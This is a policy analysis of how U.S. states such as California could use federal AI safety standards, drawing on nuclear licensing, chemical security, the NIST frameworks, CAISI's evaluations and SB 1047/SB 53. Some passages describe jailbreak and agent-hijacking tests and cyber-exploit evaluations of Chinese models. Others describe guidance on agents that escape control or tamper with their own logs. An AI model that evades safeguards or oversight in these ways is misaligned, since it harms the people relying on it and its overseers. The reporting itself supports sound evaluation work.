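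Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told WBAA that this worries him because Indiana could not protect its workers more strictly if the NRC loosened its rules. The NRC is rewriting nearly all its regulations under a May 2025 order from President Trump. Lyman described two proposals. One would drop the principle that companies should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. The other would let workers exceed the annual limit in some years if their five-year average stays within it.

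Lyman's point holds for basic exposure standards, but not for everything an agreement state does. Section 274 expressly allows states to set stricter standards than the federal ones for waste from processing uranium ore. Indiana requires certain reports of lost or stolen material within 15 days instead of 30. States can also act first on a new technology, as Tennessee did when it adopted licensing rules for fusion machines in June 2026 while the NRC was still working on its own. But agreement states must match the federal limits on radiation exposure, whether those limits are tightened or relaxed. A state that joined a similar program for AI would be making the same trade, and might regret it if a later administration relaxed the federal rules.

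### What AI has in common with nuclear licensing, and what it lacks

The nuclear program shows how regulators can manage with fewer of the scarce experts that OpenAI worried about. Indiana expects to supervise its 213 licenses with the equivalent of four full-time professionals. It needs so few because the NRC does much of the hardest technical work centrally. Under Indiana's rules, for example, manufacturers of sealed radioactive sources go to the NRC to have their designs evaluated. Indiana's staff learned the job by going along on federal inspections and training in licensing at an NRC regional office. The NRC's *Agreement State Communications for 2026* (2026) lists an April licensing course in Albany for state employees.

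In an equivalent system for AI, a federal body would test what models can do, and states would check whether developers follow their safety plans and report incidents. The need for secrecy also supports this division. Section 274 keeps the protection of nuclear secrets federal but still lets states take over licensing hospitals' use of radioactive material. Similarly, a state inspector could verify that a company had run a promised test without seeing classified details of the weapon it concerned.

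The parallel between radioactive materials and AI is weaker on geography. A radioactive source sits in a particular building, where an inspector can count what is there, and the people most at risk from it live or work nearby. The leading AI developers are also concentrated in a few places, especially California, which makes it practical for one state to supervise them. But a model can be copied and could harm people anywhere. This strengthens the objection that California would in effect be deciding for the whole country, especially since it gets more of the industry's jobs and tax revenue than other states do.

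The largest difference is that AI has no federal licensing statute. Section 274 works because the NRC has exclusive authority that it can give up to a state and take back if the state regulates poorly. The federal AI institute has no such authority, so Congress would have to create a federal regulator before the states could share its work.

Even then, the handover could be slow. Indiana passed its enabling law in 2022 and took over its licenses four years later, even though the program was already six decades old. If Anthropic was right about how soon serious misuse might become possible, an agreement program for AI would probably come too late to be the first protection against it, and states would need rules that can operate before the program exists.

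### Chemical plants and a federal program that lapsed

Chemical security is closer to the AI dispute because Congress and a state both passed laws to guard against deliberate attacks. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Under the resulting program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, companies that held certain chemicals above set quantities had to report them. The department then identified the high-risk sites, about 3,200 in the program's last years. Each of these sites wrote a security plan, and the department approved the plan and inspected the site. The department could not reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure, such as a fence of a given height. SB 1047 would have given AI developers some of the same flexibility in their safety plans, though no official would have approved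 the plans in advance.

New Jersey already had its own rules. The state has many chemical plants close to densely populated areas, and after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, it passed the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, which requires plants with especially dangerous substances to plan against accidental releases. In 2005 the state added security requirements. It also required plants covered by the act to study whether they could use safer chemicals or store smaller amounts, which would reduce the harm an attack could cause. The federal program did not require such a study.

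When the department issued its first rules in 2007, it appeared to claim broad power to override state requirements, and New Jersey's representatives in Congress objected. That December, Congress passed a clause letting states adopt more stringent security rules unless those rules actually conflicted with the federal program. Congress thus set a federal minimum that states could exceed, even though terrorism is about as clear a national security matter as a domestic regulator handles.

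The program's authority needed periodic renewal, and the federal floor disappeared when that authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked quick passage in the Senate. The federal government could no longer require plants to carry out their security plans, inspect them under the program, or make them submit employees' names for checks against the terrorist watchlist. Federal rules on chemical accidents remained in force under other statutes, but they mainly address unintended leaks and explosions.

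New Jersey's requirements survived because they rested on state authority, but few other states had comparable security rules. New Jersey also could not replace everything that was lost, since it does not run the federal watchlist and has no power over a plant in Texas. A state law is therefore useful when federal rules lapse, but it covers only one state and works poorly for tasks that depend on federal intelligence.

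The lapse also shows that a federal program may not stay in place once enacted, which complicates the usual advice to wait for Congress. The chemical security program had existed for 16 years and had almost no opponents in the House, but it ended because the Senate did not act by the deadline.

### Legal defenses based on NIST frameworks

Data security law gives states a lighter way to use federal expertise. In 2014 NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework that describes how an organization can identify its risks, protect its systems, and detect, respond to and recover from attacks. Ohio's legislature gave companies an incentive to follow it.

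Under Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, a company that suffers a data breach can defend itself against certain lawsuits by showing that it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to the NIST framework or another listed standard. For example, if hackers steal a retailer's customer records and the customers sue for negligence, the retailer has a complete defense to the claim that poor security caused the breach if it proves that it had kept up such a program. A retailer without a program has not broken the act, but it must defend itself in the ordinary way.

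Two later state laws did something similar with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023:

- **Colorado's 2024 AI law** was about discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. As enacted, it offered a defense to a company that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of the NIST framework or an equivalent. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the law became the target of a lawsuit.
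- **Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act** took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's most recent profile for generative AI, a companion to the main framework, or with another recognized framework.

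These laws need very few state experts because NIST's staff write the framework, companies apply it, and courts review how it was applied only when there is a dispute. The laws also avoid most of the argument over whether guidance should become compulsory, since a company may ignore the framework and accept the legal risk.

For catastrophic risks, though, a defense of this kind has a serious weakness, because it influences a company only through the fear of being sued or penalized. That fear works tolerably well for data breaches, which are frequent and which most companies survive. But an attack that killed thousands of people might be the first of its kind, and the damages could exceed what the developer could pay. A state that wants precautions before the first disaster needs a duty that applies in advance, which a NIST-based defense can at most supplement. The framework also has to be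 specific, and the NIST AI framework is a general guide to managing risk. A developer could follow it conscientiously and still have no agreed test for whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

### Adopting a federal document, now or forever

When a state law refers to a federal standard, its drafters have to decide what happens when the standard changes. They can adopt the standard as it stands on a given date, or they can also adopt all its future versions, which lawyers call dynamic incorporation. Dynamic incorporation can violate a state constitution because it lets federal officials change state law without a decision by the state's lawmakers.

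Oklahoma provides an example of each. The Oklahoma Department of Environmental Quality's *Radiation Management*, a draft rule for the state's nuclear materials program, uses a fixed date. It defines references to the NRC's regulations as references to one annual edition, and it replaces the January 1, 2021 edition with that of January 1, 2023. If the NRC had changed an exposure limit in mid-2022, the new limit would not have entered Oklahoma's rules until state officials updated the date. With a fixed date, the public can see exactly which text applies and a state official has to approve each change, but the state adopts federal changes later.

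The Supreme Court of Oklahoma considered the automatic kind in *City of Oklahoma City v. State ex rel. Oklahoma Dept. of Labor* (1995). Oklahoma required builders on public projects to pay at least the prevailing local wage. The state's elected labor commissioner originally determined that wage, but from 1981 the law required the commissioner to adopt whatever figure the U.S. Department of Labor had set for federal projects. When the figures rose sharply in late 1994, Oklahoma City asked the commissioner to review them, and she replied that she had no authority to do so.

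The court struck down the law, finding that the legislature had handed an important decision to a federal agency without giving it any standards to follow. Oklahoma voters could not hold the agency's officials to account, and the city could not challenge a wrong figure within the state. The court relied on a 1956 Arkansas decision against a similar law. Without the clause, nobody in Oklahoma had the power to set the wage, so the whole act was invalid.

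The ruling leaves room for some state laws that refer to federal decisions. The judges contrasted Oklahoma's law with Connecticut's and Oregon's, which nobody had challenged. Connecticut's commissioner could adopt the federal wage or hold a hearing and set a different one. Oregon allowed the federal figure only where local data were missing. The most important difference seems to have been that Oklahoma's law gave no state official a choice.

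States differ in how readily they accept future changes to the material they adopt. Indiana's application to the NRC describes state rules as incorporating federal amendments whenever the NRC changes its regulations. A 2013 text of *Incorporation by Reference*, from North Carolina's NCDHHS, adopts federal radiation rules "including any subsequent amendments and editions". The Louisiana Division of Administration's guidance for agencies, also titled *Incorporation by Reference*, warns against adopting material that could later change substantially without review.

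In October 2026 the NRC proposed to exempt more uses of radioactive material from licensing. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026), companies in agreement states generally cannot use the new exemptions until the state changes its own rules or agrees not to enforce them. Where a state's automatic clause works as intended, companies do not have to wait, but the state loses its opportunity to object.

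Cornell law professor Michael Dorf writes in *Dynamic Incorporation Of Foreign Law* that automatically adopting another government's law saves lawmakers effort, can produce better rules, and helps governments coordinate. But it also gives away lawmaking power, and the loss is greater when that power is harder to take back. In a passage quoted in *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013), he adds that it "cedes some measure of political accountability to actors answerable to a different polity."

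Both kinds of clause have greater drawbacks for AI than for radiation. Developers release new AI models every few months, so a fixed date with a two-year gap like Oklahoma's could leave a state applying tests designed for systems that nobody uses anymore. Automatic adoption is also riskier because the state would be adopting guidance, which an agency can generally revise or withdraw with much less procedure than a regulation requires. To change a regulation, the NRC usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Ohio's data security law reduces the problem by giving companies a year to conform to a revised framework and by leaving them free not to use it.

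A mandatory state rule on frontier models would need more protection than that. The Connecticut wage law suggests one safe design, in which a state official decides whether to accept each new federal version and can set a different standard if the federal one is unsuitable. SB 53 is partly similar, since a California office chooses which federal documents count. Under this design, the state needs at least a few people who understand AI well enough to tell a good federal standard from a bad one.

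## What the federal AI safety institute has produced and who can use it

Anthropic expected the AI Safety Institute to produce the federal standards for frontier AI that a state official would need to choose from. When the company wrote to Newsom in August 2024, the institute was nine months old and had just released a draft guide to preventing the misuse of AI models. It has since carried out more than 40 evaluations, published some careful technical work and changed its name twice. But it seems never to have finished the draft guide, which is the document closest to what Anthropic predicted.

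### Voluntary testing agreements

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to write guidelines that would help developers test their models for dangerous abilities. The department set up the institute inside NIST the next month. The institute needed a developer's consent to test a model before release.

On August 29, 2024, the day the California Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share new models with the institute before releasing them (GZERO Media, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for this to happen "at the national level", which GZERO Media read as a further rebuke to California. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders did not know how much access the institute would get or whether it could ask a company to delay a release.

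Ball worried about private deals replacing lawmaking, but the secrecy is also a practical problem for states. If California does not know what the institute may examine, it cannot treat federal testing as evidence that a model is safe.

### The guide to misuse

The draft guide is called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or NIST AI 800-1. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that is very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. The term covers much the same systems as "frontier model". Wiener was referring to the first draft, from July 2024, when he told Lofgren that NIST had already published guidance.

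The second draft, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has seven objectives, which follow a model from planning to release:

1. **Identify the risk.** Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, each describing a likely attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, and the tasks the model could help with. It counts only the risk that the model adds to what existing tools already allow.
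2. **Plan.** The developer decides which safeguards each dangerous ability would require, and what it will do if they prove too weak.
3. **Protect the model.** If theft of the weights would be dangerous, the developer secures them, and it adjusts or halts development if it learns that the risk of theft has grown.
4. **Measure.** The developer starts with cheap automated tests and moves to slower, more realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear. It also hires a red team, which is a group that plays the attacker and tries to get past the safeguards.
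5. **Reduce the risk before release.** The developer bases its decision to release the model on evidence that the safeguards work.
6. **Watch for misuse** after release and respond to it.
7. **Disclose** how the company manages these risks.

For many of the practices, the institute lists records that could show a developer had followed them. For each red-team exercise, these include its goal, the risks it addressed, the team's composition, expertise, time and access, and a summary of the results. For each test of a model's abilities, they include a description detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test.

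These lists are probably the most useful part of the guide for a state, because inspectors can check that a record exists and covers the right points even if they can't judge the biology. Indiana's inspectors similarly supervise users of radioactive sources whose designs the NRC has evaluated.

The guide's main standards are much harder to enforce. For example, it says safeguards should be "proportionate to the model's misuse risk", but the institute gives no level of risk at which a company should withhold a model. It lets developers meet the objectives in the way they consider appropriate. The institute explained that methods for measuring these risks were still new, that good test results might not carry over to the real world, and that few techniques existed for judging whether safeguards were adequate. This explanation supports Lofgren's point about immature science, and it comes from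 the experts she wanted California to wait for.

The draft has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. In the main text, the institute warns that realistically rehearsing a weapons attack may be too dangerous, and that developers may lack the expertise to assess the risk because information about such weapons may be closely guarded. It gives government agencies the job of coordinating work on sensitive risks in classified settings. It also cautions that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a developer does. On cyber risk, it says a developer may need separate threat profiles for a criminal group and a foreign government, because they might use the same ability to find software flaws in different ways.

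According to Digital Policy Alert, public comment on the second draft began on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning. The institute had also based the guide on the National AI Initiative Act, which remained law, so the revocation alone did not necessarily end the project. An update to Werner's (2024) blog post, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, describes the guide as still active in August 2025. However, NIST's list of its recent AI work includes later documents in the same series but no final version of the guide.

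### What changed under the Trump administration

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that governments had used national security as a pretext for regulation, and his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's mission changed less than its tone. CAISI still had to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers through voluntary agreements, but it now also had to compare American models with foreign ones and look for hidden vulnerabilities in the foreign models.

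TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that in late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", with no change in the technologies covered. CAISI was therefore renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as before, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That task does not mention the states, but the administration also has a task force to sue states over their AI laws, so the center is unlikely to try to help a state write stricter ones.

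#### Money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. The AI Security Institute, its British counterpart, has almost six times the money by that count and more than three times the staff. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for the work the administration has assigned. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

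The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

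The center still had no permanent director in November. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the center more influence and money.

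#### More agreements, less publicity

Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test models before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none so that evaluators could see what the models could do. Some testing could take place in classified settings.

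The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the three agreements from its website later that month. A Wall Street Journal story, carried in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes the removal to instructions from the White House. It also reports that in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order that gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in classified cyber testing. CAISI kept testing models internally. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers.

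The center has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped. It released an assessment of a Chinese model on July 8, about a month after the reported order to stop, and another assessment two weeks later. It also helped publish new guidance in October. The model assessments it has released since June are about Chinese systems, so a halt may still apply to reports on American ones.

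### Public tests of Chinese models

The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In the first evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standardized sets of test tasks.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models are much less secure than American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Lutnick presented the results as proof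 that "American AI dominates".

In a second study, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity. It combined the results with a statistical method developed for school exams, which estimates an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Fitting these numbers to all the results gives each model one score that accounts for differences in task difficulty.

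DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's rate at 32%.

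The July assessments gave less evidence of a large American lead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier.

CAISI then worked with the British institute on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results four days before the date by which the company planned to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests:

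- **Writing exploits.** The model received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and had to write code to exploit them. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
- **Attacking a network.** The model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

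Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and poorly protected networks.

A state attorney general would find this kind of evidence valuable, but the companies it concerns are among the hardest for a state to reach. The studies do give scores for some named American models, such as 71% for GPT-5.5. But California could do little with that number, because no federal document specifies what score would make a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

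### Guidance on testing and incidents

Most of CAISI's recent guidance is about how to test well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on running automated tests, with comments due by March 2026. A companion document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. If a model answers 60 of 100 biology questions correctly, its score on that test is 60%, but a regulator wants to know how well it would do on similar questions that the test left out. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that the two figures can differ and need separate calculations. A third document, AI 800-4, covers monitoring AI systems after release. These documents would help a state judge the quality of a company's tests, but they don't specify which abilities to test for or what to do about the results.

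Two newer projects relate more closely to weapons risks. CAISSI is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" is the administration's new term for AI, and uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. In a typical uplift study, researchers give two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and compare the results.

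The other project is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot invalidate the test by training on it. That secrecy would be awkward in a state regulation, because a company could not see the test it was legally required to pass.

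On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the most specific guidance, a set of ten practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Under these practices, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes in detail, companies should let an agent connect only to approved network addresses, keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and automatically shut down an agent that misbehaves. Before restarting, they should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should approve the level of risk before a training run begins or resumes.

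An inspector could check most of these practices. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company has acted reasonably, although the agencies say they are voluntary and have no legal purpose.

But the practices address a different danger from the one Anthropic had in mind. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. A hacker tricking an agent into attacking a hospital does not count, because the hacker instructed it. The practices are therefore useful for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, but much less useful for the risk that a person uses one to attack a network or grow a pathogen.

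### What a state could enforce

Sorted by their use to a state regulator, the federal outputs fall into these groups:

| Availability | Outputs | Main limit for a state |
|---|---|---|
| Public and specific enough to enforce | The October 2026 incident practices; the lists of records in AI 800-1 | The practices are about loss of control, not misuse; AI 800-1 is a draft |
| Public but general | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; the broad objectives of AI 800-1; AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 | They explain how to manage or measure risk, but not how much is acceptable |
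| Public evidence about particular models | The assessments of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | They mainly concern developers in China |
| Not public | CAISI's unpublished evaluations under company agreements; held-out test questions | The state depends on what CAISI or a company chooses to share |
| Classified | The NSA-led cyber tests | The state cannot see the threshold or the results |

NIST's advice has often become binding because another authority required it. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of NIST's catalog of security controls, which federal rules require contractors to follow. A state can likewise require compliance with anything in the first two rows, though it would first have to make the general documents more precise.

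The last two rows are different because, under the Supremacy Clause, a state cannot direct a federal agency's work unless Congress allows it. California could not order the institute to finish AI 800-1, test a certain model or hand over its results. Like anyone, the state could request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law exempts classified material and confidential business information. It would probably do better to require developers to disclose what outside testers found, though secrecy rules or the terms of an agreement might prevent this.

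AI companies' voluntary disclosures have so far revealed more about British findings than American ones. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

CAISI can choose to share its methods with other public bodies. In March 2026, it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, work out how to assess AI systems before and after deployment (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). A similar agreement would suit a state that had to review developers' safety plans, but CAISI would have to be willing, and a later director could decline to renew it.

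### Dependence and continuity

Opponents of tying state law to the institute could cite most of what happened after January 2025. A new president redirected the office without a vote in Congress. His officials removed a director within days, took down an announcement and told the staff to stop publishing. They also moved important testing into classified channels, and a state cannot base rules on a classified standard it is not allowed to read. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August and had not released it by September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

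A counterargument is that the technical work continued. The institute kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, renegotiated its agreements with developers instead of dropping them, and added three more companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who was the institute's head of AI safety under Biden, still held that post in mid-2026. CAISI also does not appear to have adjusted its published numbers to suit a political message. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it reported that the new DeepSeek model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Budd's letter suggests that the center has support from both parties, as does a bill by a Republican and a Democratic senator to write it into law (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

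Both accounts are largely accurate, but they concern different kinds of work. Testing continued after the change of administration, while the guide on preventing misuse, AI 800-1, stalled. States need such a guide more than test results, because their officials can write a rule from published advice but not from a confidential evaluation. The institute's small budget and the difficulty of the science may explain some of the delay. However, the center did work on statistical methods, Chinese models and incident response, so the neglect of AI 800-1 looks at least partly like a choice.

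### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

If Newsom had signed the bill, California's Government Operations Agency would have had until January 1, 2027, to issue audit rules and safety guidance consistent with federal guidance. The federal institute's name changes probably would not have mattered, because the office is the same and the bill also named NIST.

It is less clear whether a draft counts as guidance. If only finished documents count, the guidance would include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI, AI 800-3 and 800-4, and the October incident practices. None of these sets a level of biological or cyber risk at which an auditor should object. The incident practices would have had the most effect. For example, it would have been hard for California to let auditors approve a company whose agents could tamper with their own logs. But the agency would have had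 only eleven weeks to compare its nearly finished rules with the incident practices.

If drafts also count, the list includes AI 800-1, and the audit rules would have had to fit its advice. For example, it advises that red teams be independent of the developer and know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. A developer could have challenged this in court by arguing that a document released for comment, and apparently never completed, is not yet guidance. The draft on uplift would have been even more open to this challenge, because its comment period ends more than seven weeks after California's deadline.

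California might have avoided this argument. Consistency with federal guidance was only a minimum, so the agency could have copied AI 800-1's lists of records into its audit rules on its own authority. Auditors would then have checked, for instance, who took part in each red-team exercise, how long it lasted and what it found. Anthropic suggested something close to this, and it would have burdened companies less than the detailed rules Anthropic feared, because they would have documented their own methods. California would have needed nothing further from the institute after January 2025. The state would still have had to rely on developers, auditors and the one weapons specialist on its board for judgments that depend on secret knowledge, such as whether a model's advice on a pathogen goes dangerously beyond the published literature.

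The law might also have given an administration opposed to state AI laws a reason to have the institute publish less or keep its advice vague, because each new federal document could have raised California's minimum requirements. It is hard to say how strong that reason would have been. The administration published the incident practices in October 2026 even though SB 53, which also allows California to give legal force to certain federal documents, was already law.

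## California's SB 53 and its route for federal standards

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to convene experts to propose something more workable. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, led the group. According to CalMatters (2025), its March 2025 draft suggested that outsiders evaluate advanced models and that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers. The draft also raised the idea of a system for telling the government when a company develops a model with dangerous abilities.

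The final version, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out on June 17. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies largely choose their own safety methods but disclose them, and others check the results. It took no position on any particular bill. Three weeks later, Wiener rewrote his smaller bill, SB 53, around these recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

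Lawmakers then removed much of the verification from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes they made to answer opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of models used internally confidential. They also required companies to report some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm.

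Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as filling a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact a comprehensive AI policy.

### What developers must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) distinguishes between frontier developers, which train models above the computing threshold, and large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

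| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish material changes and a justification within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
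| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk |

The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

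A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, but the developer must follow the framework it writes. If a developer promises to have outside experts test every new model for biological risks and then skips the test, it has broken state law.

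Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, which SB 53 does not require. However, SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing this fine.

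According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 a step forward but wanted stronger minimum risk thresholds and considered the penalties weak even compared with those in the European Union's AI Act.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company still thought frontier AI safety was "best addressed at the federal level", but it wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It had taken the same position on SB 1047, though it was much more hesitant about that bill. It preferred disclosure to what it called the prescriptive technical mandates of SB 1047.

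Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly required things the company already did. It said it still wanted a law because competing developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs, and a legal duty would stop them from gaining an advantage that way. Anthropic also wanted companies to disclose more detail about their tests than SB 53 required, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

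In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI instead asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had had such an agreement with the federal AI institute for a year. The idea has some merit, because it would spare companies two sets of similar obligations and rely on the government body with access to classified knowledge. But California would have accepted a voluntary agreement in place of a published plan it could enforce. Neither the state nor the public could read the terms of the institute's agreements, and the institute could not fine a company that broke one.

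The Legislature adopted a much smaller version of the idea. SB 53 lets a developer meet a federal standard in place of a state one only for incident reporting, and only if Cal OES has approved the federal document. A testing agreement would probably not qualify, since the statute refers to a "law, regulation, or guidance document".

Some business groups opposed any such law. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that it would make developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

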